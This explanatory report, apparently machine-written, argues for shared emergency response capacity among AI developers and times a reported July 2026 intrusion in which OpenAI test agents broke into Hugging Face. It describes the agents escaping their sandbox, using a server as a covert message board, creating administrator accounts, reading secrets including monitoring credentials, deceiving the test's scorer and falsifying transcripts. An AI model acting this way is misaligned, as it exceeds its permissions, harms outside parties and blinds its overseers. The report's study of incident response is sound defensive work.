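# Shared emergency response capacity for serious AI incidents among competing developers

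## What responding to a serious AI incident involves

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train and operate the most capable AI models. When one of their systems causes serious harm, or seems about to, someone has to work out what is happening, stop it and warn the people affected. Shared emergency response capacity is a proposal to speed up that work. Competing developers would jointly pay in advance for responders, contracts and equipment that any of them could use in an emergency.

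As of December 2026, no group of rival developers appears to have set up a shared standing emergency response team. Each developer has its own staff, commercial security firms sell help, and several developers exchange safety information through an industry body. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to adapt its core incident response guidance to AI and convene a community of practitioners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

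### What counts as a serious incident

A serious incident is an event in which an AI system, or an attack on one, causes or nearly causes large-scale harm, or in which an AI system escapes its operator's control. This definition covers very different emergencies.

One kind of serious incident is an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through long tasks on its own) breaking into other people's computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and, without being told to, got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). US agencies now call this an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and so compromises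 the limits its operator set. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas here the AI system is the source. The agencies' definition excludes an agent that obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in its input. That exclusion is sensible in a standards document, but responders often won't know in the first hour whether the agent was following an attacker's instructions, so a response team needs a definition that covers both cases.

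A different problem arises when someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever has a copy can run the model without its owner's safeguards or monitoring. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy listed "a security incident involving model weights" among the scenarios the company would prepare for and rehearse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this passage and criticises it for not specifying what Anthropic would do. A developer may have few options after such a theft. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the tools a developer has for restraining a dangerous model: blocking users, limiting how much they can ask, removing features, prohibiting some uses and shutting the model down. All of these require the developer to still control access to the model.

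The remaining example is misuse, where the model runs as normal and a person uses it to hurt others. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) describes an August 2026 warning from the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. In a biological case, a user might get a model's help to make a pathogen. The developer could close the user's account and hand over the records, but it could not secure the laboratory.

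### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes the two most clearly. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

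Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge before anything in particular has gone wrong. A developer that discovers a new way to trick models into bypassing their safeguards might tell its rivals, as Forum members have agreed to do since March 2025. All participants both give and receive information, and they share it only while they trust that it will not be used against them.

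Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a qualifying event has occurred, so that the authority knows what is going on. A law or an agreement usually requires this one-way notice, often by a deadline.

Incident response means containing, investigating and recovering from an incident once someone has identified it. Responders work in real time, under pressure, and without most of the facts.

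The Forum also warns that requiring companies to report incidents "does not automatically generate the capacity to respond to them." A regulator can receive an accurate report and have nobody to send in response. The Forum therefore wants institutions to build response capacity alongside reporting duties, with named staff and clear protocols. Its members would have to file the reports, which is a reason for some caution about its other advice, such as keeping the definition of a reportable incident narrow. The warning about capacity is harder to attribute to self-interest, because building that capacity would cost the members money.

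### Six intervals

Under the Forum's definition, response starts when somebody identifies the incident, but harm can start well before that. Finding out where time is lost requires measuring from the first harmful act. It helps to split the total time into response intervals, each with a start and end that can be timed.

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first harmful act takes place | An alert reaches someone able to look into it |
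| Escalation | The alert arrives | Someone with authority to stop the system knows about it |
| Attribution | Someone sees harm without knowing its source | They know whose AI system is behind it |
| Mobilisation | Someone decides to call for help | The right people are at work, with the access and tools they need |
| Containment | Responders take their first action | The incident has stopped spreading |
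| Notification | Responders learn who is affected or at risk | Those people have a warning they can use |

Attribution here means finding the company whose model is responsible, since that company can halt the run. In cybersecurity, the term usually means naming the attacker. Victims may not know whose model was used. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first public account of the July intrusion, Hugging Face stated that it did not know which model had powered the agents.

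O'Brien and colleagues worked through a hypothetical case that shows most of the sequence. A developer relaxes the limit on how many requests customers can make per hour, which turns out to make autonomous agents practical. Investigative journalists then find that a political group has been using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. Detection ends when the developer's security team learns of this from the press. Escalation follows, as the team's manager takes the story to the chief information security officer and arranges an emergency meeting. Attribution takes no time because everyone already knows the model's name, and mobilisation is short because a playbook for this kind of misuse exists. The team restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, then tells customers, government agencies and other companies in the industry.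 The follow-up takes several months. This recovery work matters, but the six intervals leave it out because the harm should have stopped spreading by then.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga lists recent delays in detecting, reporting and confirming AI incidents. A fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach in May by its Gemini model. These figures measure different things. Anthropic's is the time to detection, while OpenAI's covers the whole period from breach to notification, so on its own it doesn't show whether the company was slow to notice the breach, investigate it or report it. Anyone deciding what to fund would need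 to know which of these steps caused the delay.

The intervals can also overlap. A company can warn possible victims while it is shutting systems down, and one team can trace the source of an attack while another blocks it. When two tasks run at the same time, speeding up the faster one doesn't get both done any sooner.

Preparation helps only if it shortens a delay that affects the outcome. Suppose an agent is moving through a company's systems with stolen passwords. It takes ten days for anyone to notice, two more to find out who operates the agent, and eight hours to get a forensics firm working, after which the firm stops the agent quickly. A contract that cuts the eight hours to two saves six hours out of more than twelve days. If the victim can cancel the passwords itself without knowing who operates the agent, attribution no longer delays containment at that company. It still matters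 to everyone else, because the agent can attack other targets.

Which interval matters most depends on the incident. With a runaway agent, it is likely to be the time between the first harmful act and the shutdown. With stolen weights, the developer cannot get the copy back once the transfer has finished, so early detection helps far more than a fast forensics team the following day. In a biological misuse case, the most urgent step may be to call the police or a health agency, with closing the account much less urgent.

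Human responders also have limits, however well prepared they are. At a NIST workshop attended by more than 400 people in May 2026, participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports. In those cases, an automatic shutdown has to begin the containment before people take over.

### Forms of advance preparation

A standing team consists of people whose regular job is incident response and who are available immediately. It mainly shortens escalation and mobilisation, because nobody has to work out whom to call or pull them off other work. O'Brien and colleagues suggested modelling such a team on security operations centres, the dedicated teams that many large organisations typically run around the clock.

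An on-call arrangement is cheaper than a dedicated response team. People with other jobs take turns answering alerts within a fixed time, so someone looks at each alert sooner. Intruding agents spread through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. An on-call rota doesn't help with an attack that never sets off an alert.

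A retainer is a contract, signed and priced in advance, that requires an outside firm to send responders when called, so the parties don't have to negotiate terms during an incident. Similarly, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a program called *Situational Awareness and Incident Response* that uses pre-arranged purchase agreements to give federal agencies quick access to security products and services.

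A surge pool is a list of vetted experts who have agreed to join a response when a crisis is too big for the regular staff. Recruiting and vetting them in advance saves time during the crisis, and could save a lot if the work needs, say, a virologist and a specialist in model behaviour in the same week.

Reserved equipment means computing power, software, model access, storage and communication lines kept ready for an incident. It speeds up investigation, and also containment when that depends on understanding the attack. When Hugging Face investigated an attack, it first tried to analyse the attackers' logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) on its own machines, and finished in hours a reconstruction that it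 said would usually take days. It advised others to have such a model vetted and ready beforehand.

An effective response also depends on decisions made in advance. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, tells organisations to work out before any incident what they can isolate without breaking their own service, and what harm doing nothing would cause. He attributes good responses to this tedious preparation rather than to speed on the day. A team that arrives within the hour can still lose a day waiting for somebody to decide whether it may switch anything off.

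### Who responds today, and who else has to act

Today the affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff handle most of the response. According to the Forum, they may bring in outside lawyers, forensic consultants and cybersecurity contractors, and in serious cases they coordinate with government agencies. OpenAI and Hugging Face both followed this pattern in the July intrusion. OpenAI's technical report describes a response by teams from across the company, with outside counsel and experts hired to assist counsel, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Hugging Face used its own staff and outside forensic specialists, and reported the matter to law enforcement.

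That can be enough when an incident stays inside one company, but incidents often spread further. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by four developers between July and October 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half reached an outside party. That proportion is rough, because the author's company sells security services and the count depends on what developers chose to disclose, but it suggests that incidents cross company boundaries fairly often.

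When an incident spreads from one organization to another, stopping it takes action by more than one of them. The developer can halt its agents, but only the victim can cancel its own passwords, search its own logs and rebuild its own machines. If the agents got in through a flaw in somebody else's software, the supplier has to write the patch. Cloud providers and other online services may have to help too, because an agent may be using many of them at once. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a point from the NIST workshop that isolating a single machine may then fail to contain the agent. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the July agents had got into accounts on four services besides Hugging Face, which meant more companies to notify.

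Responding to a serious AI incident may require cooperation between rival developers. A victim who cannot tell whose model is attacking may have to ask several developers, because each can check only its own records. A flaw that let one company's agents escape its test environment may also exist in another's. A user whom one developer bans for seeking help with a weapon can open an account with a competitor the same day. A company that withdraws a dangerous model on its own may lose customers to rivals selling something similar, and O'Brien and colleagues list this among the reasons a developer might hesitate to withdraw one.

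State-backed theft is another reason to look beyond the individual company for incident response. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers face threats from nation-states that none of them can handle alone. The experts consulted for the paper ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among possible security projects for cost-effectiveness, but not in the top ten for importance. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security.

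In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 100 organisations that signed an open letter calling for a "collective response" to AI-powered cyber attacks. The signatories asked developers to provide model access, significant funding, training and hands-on support, but The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that they did not specify amounts.

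## Where the time went in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 intrusion is the easiest serious incident to time, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both published dated accounts of it. OpenAI's technical report gives the time of many events to the minute. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but the independent researchers OpenAI gave access to did not examine its response, so the dates for OpenAI's side rest largely on its own account.

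OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct route to the internet. All the agents could reach one internal server, which supplied software packages. The agents used this server as a message board, and later exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet. There they found publicly exposed login credentials of Hugging Face users, which gave them a way into Hugging Face's systems.

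Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the attack mainly served to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from the research group Redwood Research.

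The table below is based on OpenAI's report, with times in UTC. "First disclosure" is the first confirmed time that a Hugging Face production server sent the agents internal data, including credentials.

| Date and time | Event | Distance from first disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, hour not given | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | About 2 weeks before |
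| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the package server fails | 5 days 9 hours before |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | 3 days 5 hours before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First disclosure of Hugging Face production secrets | – |
| 13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face ends | About 2 days after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | About 5 days after |
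| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | About 6 days after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert | 8 days 7 hours after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test runs | 8 days 13 hours after |
| 20 July | The companies link their two investigations | About 9 days after |
| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and inference (running) of the main model involved | About 2 weeks after |

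OpenAI's alert on 19 July came 8 days, 7 hours and 25 minutes after first disclosure. Its responders took another 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. Four days passed between Hugging Face's public notice and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack.

The eight-day figure makes OpenAI's detection look better than it was. The agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems triggered the 19 July alert, and OpenAI had no alert about the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of its role even later, and from Hugging Face.

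### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's staff had seen the underlying behaviour well before July. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response."

The 27 June alert was about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. On-call staff nevertheless advised that OpenAI did not have to stop the run. Agents had obtained administrator access to the server the evening before, and they kept using that access until 4 July, when their heavy traffic brought the server down.

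OpenAI reacted much faster to the failed server. Within five and a half hours of opening a security incident on 5 July, responders had taken the server offline and replaced it with a rebuilt one. They cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator access, and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again by another route.

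According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in late May, about forty days before the response. More responders on 5 July would not have shortened this delay in escalation unless somebody had told them what their colleagues already knew.

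Journalists heard similar accounts before OpenAI published its own. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai (2026), in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, cite three people who described an agent leaving notes on how to get around OpenAI's internal constraints. One person told them that monitoring systems had ended up disconnected in earlier tests. The journalists could not establish whether either event was connected to the July attack. An OpenAI spokeswoman alleged "several inaccuracies" in the article without naming any.

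Stopping the run on 27 June probably would not have prevented the intrusion on its own, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards, using a rebuilt server. The decision to restart on 7 July may therefore have mattered more than the decision to continue on 27 June. A technical clean-up after an earlier stop would probably have achieved about as much as the 5 July response, which the agents got around in a little over two days. An earlier stop would have helped if it had made someone ask why isolated agents were talking to each other, and if OpenAI had then kept the tests off until it had an answer.

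OpenAI trained the main model during the weeks when the message board and the internet access existed, and found that training had reinforced the agents' use of improvised channels. Halting one test run in late June would not have undone that, but acting on the late-May sighting might have, because some of the training was still to come.

#### OpenAI's claim about better monitoring

Better monitoring looks more promising than a different decision by the on-call staff. OpenAI already ran chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works, on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If OpenAI dates the breach from the first disclosure, the page would have gone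 out before 04:38 on 10 July, at least five hours before an agent found the 14 working Hugging Face credentials that let the agents in.

OpenAI made this estimate of its own system after the incident. OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for its review of past runs. Monitors may do worse on a new case than on one their makers have studied closely. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

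I find nothing implausible in the claim, though.

The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, even when they were trying to deceive the test's scorer. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized." There was also so much activity that monitors could have missed most of it and still raised an alarm. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within hours of its first message on 8 July, and sent over a thousand messages between them. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack.

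An alert only helps if the person who receives it stops the run. On 27 June the alert worked and the responders understood much of what they saw, but the run continued.

### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, published its own technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to a passage quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents were inside the company's infrastructure for roughly two and a half days. The last action the company recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July. According to noze's second-hand summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, this was after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face therefore contained the intrusion about 2 days, 9 hours and 36 minutes after first disclosure.

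The time of detection is less certain. Hugging Face wrote in its public notice of Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week," which suggests Monday 13 July, or Sunday at the earliest. If it was Monday, detection took about two days and containment followed within hours.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, noze reports. The alerts did not get high enough priority, and nobody connected them in time. The first disclosure came on a Saturday, and by 22:43 that evening, 18 hours later, the agents had administrator access across several of the company's internal clusters. Somebody at Hugging Face would have had to act that Saturday to prevent this.

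A retainer with a forensics firm would have done little to shorten this delay, because nobody yet knew there was anything to investigate. Someone on weekend duty with the authority to cut network access might have made a large difference, if the alerts had reached them. Knowing whose agents were involved would not have made a large difference, since Hugging Face cut off the attacker a week before it learned that the attack came from OpenAI's test.

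Something other than the defenders may have caused part of the slowdown after Saturday. According to noze, Hugging Face recovered 7,677 of the agents' actions from 11 July, 3,892 from 12 July and 1,130 from 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of two batches of agents stopped early on 12 July, but they do not know why. So the attack was probably shrinking before Hugging Face cut it off. If those runs had continued, the attack could have done more damage in the same response time.

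### How the companies made the link

OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and received its notice. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data. It did not yet know that its own agents were involved. Satter and colleagues, citing Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people, report instead that the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. Both accounts could be true if the customer enquiry never reached the people investigating the intrusion, but neither company has said so.

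After the 19 July alert, OpenAI's responders followed the agents' traces to an account on another company's storage service, where the agents had been keeping files that included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI realised both companies were dealing with the same incident when it received this reply.

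Credentials like these can serve as indicators, technical traces that can show two organisations are facing the same incident. OpenAI says only that the match made a common incident possible. Hugging Face then supplied two more indicators from its own investigation, the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the storage account that OpenAI had just found. Together these made coincidence very unlikely.

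The companies therefore discovered the link as a by-product of an ordinary request to cancel stolen passwords. This took a single exchange once OpenAI had found the credentials. The delay came earlier, while each company held half of the evidence.

It is unclear how much earlier OpenAI and Hugging Face could have compared notes. Hugging Face had the hostname by 20 July at the latest. The trace must date from 13 July or earlier, because the attack ended that day, but OpenAI's report does not give the day anyone at Hugging Face noticed it, and the 16 July notice does not mention it. The agents had also disguised much of their traffic. By noze's account, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators had to undo the disguise to find the rest. A list shared on 13 July might therefore have been very incomplete.

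If Hugging Face had recognised the hostname and called OpenAI on 13 July, OpenAI would have had nearly six days before its own alert. Even a call on 17 July would have given it two days. That time could have been valuable because, in one of the 19 July runs, agents regained administrator access to the package server using key material that earlier agents had left there, then took control of a research cluster. A team searching the server after a call from Hugging Face would have had a fair chance of finding that material first.

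A call made at the moment of detection could have saved Hugging Face hours at most, because the intrusion was over by the afternoon of 13 July.

A warning from OpenAI to Hugging Face could have come in time. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, agents in a different OpenAI run found six exposed Hugging Face user credentials and used them to write to the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. But if OpenAI had warned Hugging Face then, Hugging Face would have known that AI agents were finding and using its users' exposed credentials, and it could have searched for others. The 14 credentials that agents found on 10 July were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. OpenAI could have sent such a warning only if it had noticed what its agents were doing, so this too depends on better detection.

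### From alert to shutdown at OpenAI

The 19 July alert came at 12:03 UTC, which was 05:03 on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends.

Much of the worst activity inside OpenAI took place after the alert and before anyone stopped the tests. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including its security monitoring tool's credentials. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine underneath the package server. At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account on that server. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 and deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, about eight hours after the agent created it.

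A faster response would clearly have helped here. A stop within half an hour of the alert, the sort of deadline OpenAI has since set for its most severe alerts, would have come two hours before the agents read the secrets. It would not have helped Hugging Face, where the intrusion had ended six days earlier.

OpenAI does not break down the 5 hours and 34 minutes, so it is hard to tell what kind of preparation would have saved the most time. The alert was about unusual requests from accounts associated with the package server, and responders connected it to ExploitGym only later, so some of the time must have been spent finding out which of the company's many workloads was responsible. Some may also have been spent waking people up or deciding whether to stop the tests. Outside responders could not have identified the workload quickly unless they already knew OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI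 is now building a tool that halts every run of a given test across the company, which would have shortened the final step regardless of who was on duty.

Containment continued after the first runs were stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the package server that the agents had used for messages. That day, OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running at all. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything involving the main model's family, and on 25 July the company halted training and inference for the main model and models derived from it. It then identified one more version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

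A shared team would have struggled to speed up this last stretch, because finding every running copy depends on the developer's own records of what is running where. The delay may have done little harm this time, since OpenAI's list of key events includes no agent attack after 19 July.

OpenAI quickly warned the people affected once it knew what had happened. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the link, and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had already published its own notice about three days after cutting the agents off, advising users to replace their access tokens.

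### Working out what the agents had done

The investigation went on for weeks after the shutdown, partly because there was so much material. Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they warn that their data missed a small fraction of the activity.

The transcripts were not fully trustworthy, because agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different records, but a responder in the first hours of an incident could not easily tell which records were accurate.

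That gives responders a practical reason to compare an agent's transcript with records the agent could not alter. In July, Hugging Face had some of those records, having logged thousands of the agents' actions from the receiving end.

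## What shared response organisations achieved in other industries

Oil companies, nuclear operators, electricity utilities and computer security teams have all arranged to help others in their own field in an emergency. Rival AI developers don't appear to have tried this yet, so the experience of these industries is the closest thing to a test of whether preparation makes a response faster.

The evidence for shared response organisations' claims about speed varies widely in quality. Some organisations have only promised a response time. Others have met one in a drill, which shows that their people and equipment can arrive in time, but a drill involves no real hazard and no uncertainty about what has gone wrong. Response times recorded in real emergencies would be the best evidence, but they are rare.

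### Oil after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. The well beneath it, Macondo, poured oil into the Gulf of Mexico from a depth of nearly 5,000 feet for 87 days. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2012), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how BP's repeated attempts to stop the flow failed until it installed a capping stack, a large assembly of valves that fits on top of a blown-out well and closes it. Few capping stacks existed at the time. The US offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), refers in its *Deepwater Containment Drill Update, July 29, 2012* (2012) to the "months" it took to build one and latch it onto the well.

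Within days of the capping, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips, four of the largest oil companies in the Gulf, agreed to have the equipment ready before the next blowout. They committed $1 billion to the initial costs, according to ConocoPhillips' *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico*. They set up the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), a not-for-profit that owns and maintains the equipment. By the end of March 2011 it had ten members with equal shares and equal votes, as its chief executive Massey (2011) told regulators. Its first system was ready on 17 February 2011, about seven months after the founders' announcement. That is a long time, since most of the equipment was modified existing technology, according to what industry representatives told GAO.

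A separate consortium, the Helix Well Containment Group (HWCG), had 24 member operators in early 2012. Like MWCC, it keeps capping stacks in storage, but it relies heavily on contracts for ships and drilling equipment already in daily use in the Gulf. HWCG's commercial director argued in a BSEE announcement that this saves time in a crisis because the crews are already aboard and the machinery is running. Members of both groups also sign mutual aid agreements to lend equipment or provide other support to a member whose well blows out. HWCG's *Response Approach* lists technical expertise among the things its members must provide. Non-members can get help for a fee.

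Neither group supplied everything a response would need. GAO found that in at least some cases the operator had to hire another company to carry the capping stack to the well and lower it. The operator also had to adapt the group's general plan to its own well, because the well's pressure determines which stack will work and its depth determines which ships have long enough cables.

#### No containment, no permit

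Oil companies had a strong commercial reason to join. The US government suspended deepwater drilling after the explosion, and in November 2010 it told operators it would check whether they could obtain and deploy containment equipment. Officials told GAO that every operator covered by this notice that got permission to drill again had signed up with one or both groups. The first permit under the new guidance came on 28 February 2011, and HWCG counts it among its achievements. By 2013, 103 deepwater permits cited MWCC as the containment supplier, according to Offshore's *Capping stack demonstrates well control* (2013).

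The requirement is now in federal regulations, published online in the eCFR. An operator drilling from a floating facility must get its containment capability approved before it can get a drilling permit. If the approved equipment goes out of service, the operator must ask for a new evaluation. The working parts of each capping stack must be checked every quarter to confirm they function and pressure-tested about twice a year, with an independent witness.

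The general rule sets no deadline for a capping stack to arrive. A stricter rule for Arctic exploration wells drilled from mobile units requires that a stack be able to reach the well within 24 hours of a loss of control. That deadline covers only the journey, and closing the well takes longer.

#### Drills at sea

BSEE has tested the system by ordering companies to take a capping stack out to sea and fit it to a simulated wellhead on the ocean floor. It published exact times for three of these drills.

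| Drill | What the time covers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012, Shell with MWCC | From the start until the stack latched onto the wellhead | 4 days 18 hours 45 minutes |
| May 2023, Beacon Offshore Energy | The whole drill, including a pressure test | 3 days 15 hours 40 minutes |
| May 2023, Chevron with MWCC | The whole drill, including a pressure test | 4 days 13 hours 45 minutes |

Offshore reports that a ship was carrying the stack within three days of the start of the 2012 drill. Preparation on land may therefore have taken more than half the time. Rough weather delayed HWCG's first drill, in 2013, by two days. HWCG advertises that it has capped a test well in six days, and compares this with the 87 days at Macondo.

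Written plans probably helped, as did equipment. Hartley explains in *Chevron’s successful deployment of a capping stack in the Gulf of Mexico* that Chevron used a checklist of roles, responsibilities and procedures, which it calls a "Strike Plan", for its 2023 drill. In the 2013 drill, the official in charge of closing the well reported directly to the joint command of companies and agencies. Noble Energy, the operator in that drill, partly credited this change for the drill's success.

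Neither consortium appears to have capped a real blowout.

#### How much of the improvement came from preparation

Several other things changed between 2010 and the drills, and most of them made the drills easier, so preparation does not account for the whole difference between 87 days and five.

No oil was flowing at the simulated wellheads. A real blowout can bring down the riser, the long pipe between rig and well, and leave wreckage that the operator has to clear before attaching anything. BP also spent part of the 87 days on methods that failed, so building the stack doesn't explain the whole delay. In the drills, the stack also went down on a wire, which BSEE thought could be significantly faster than the pipe BP had used.

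The 2012 team was also unusually well rehearsed. Massey told an industry conference covered by the trade magazine E&P that MWCC and its members had held 20 exercises that year, taking up 28 days. The Department of the Interior's *Salazar Directs Deepwater Oil and Gas Containment Exercise* had already announced that the drill would take place that summer, so only the exact day was a surprise. BSEE still called the drill unannounced, and Massey recalled learning about it when officials turned up downstairs from his office.

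The 2023 drills address part of this objection. BSEE (2023) ordered them because many experienced people in industry and government had moved on since 2012, and it gave no public notice. The new crews still finished in under five days.

No before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of preparation. This matters less than usual for oil spills because the mechanism is simple. A company that already has a capping stack doesn't need to build one during the spill, and drills show that it can then get the stack onto a wellhead within days. The drills don't measure how many days a real blowout would add, but it would have to add a great many for the total to approach 87 days.

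Capping a well quickly would also have a large benefit, because the damage from an oil spill builds up fairly steadily. The government estimated that Macondo released over 4.9 million barrels, or about 56,000 barrels a day. At that rate, capping the well after five days would have limited the spill to about 280,000 barrels, around 6% of the actual amount.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. In response, US regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for disasters beyond those they were designed to withstand. The industry's response included a shared stock of emergency equipment, run by the Strategic Alliance for FLEX Emergency Response (SAFER). All the companies operating US nuclear plants approved the SAFER contract, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

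SAFER has centres in Memphis and Phoenix stocked with generators, pumps and hoses, and promises to deliver equipment to any US nuclear plant within 24 hours. Each centre has five full sets of equipment and keeps four ready to move at all times. According to industry figures reported by NS Energy, each centre costs about $40 million to set up and $4 million a year to run, and plant operators share the cost. Split evenly across the 64 sites operating at the time, the two centres would cost each site about $1.25 million to set up and $125,000 a year to run. That is far cheaper than MWCC's system, largely because the oil companies needed specialised equipment that worked thousands of feet under water.

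SAFER held two exercises in 2014 to show that it could deliver equipment as promised. It sent equipment by road from Memphis to Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and by air from Phoenix to the Surry plant in Virginia. Both deliveries arrived in time, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff observed the exercises. The exercises tested delivery, but SAFER also sends trained people to help plant staff set up and start the equipment, according to Southern Company, one of the plant owners.

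No US plant appears to have needed these centres in an actual emergency. The NRC inspects one centre every three years, alternating between Memphis and Phoenix, so each is inspected about every six years. This is much less often than capping stacks, which are tested quarterly.

A reactor that has lost its cooling can't wait 24 hours for help, so nuclear plans don't rely on the shared centres to speed up the first hours of a response. *National SAFER Response Centers*, a paper from the industry's trade body, NEI, divides the response into phases. A plant starts with its installed equipment, then connects portable equipment stored on site. After that, it depends on deliveries from SAFER, which can keep it going for as long as necessary.

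France's equivalent is the *Force d'action rapide nucléaire* (FARN), or nuclear rapid action force. The power company EDF created it after Fukushima to bring crews and equipment to any of EDF's nuclear plants within 24 hours. FARN has regional teams at four plants, and its crews can relieve local staff and run pumps and generators. It holds exercises, but no reactor accident in France has tested the 24-hour target.

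EDF runs every commercial reactor in France, so FARN is not evidence that rivals can cooperate. EDF also employs FARN's responders, owns their equipment and can train them on its own reactor designs without asking a competitor for access.

### Electricity utilities and storms

Electricity utilities have the most experience with real emergencies. When a storm brings down power lines across a region, US utilities send each other repair crews under mutual assistance agreements, and the utility that receives help pays for it. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, tens of thousands of workers travelled from across the US and Canada to restore power in the Northeast.

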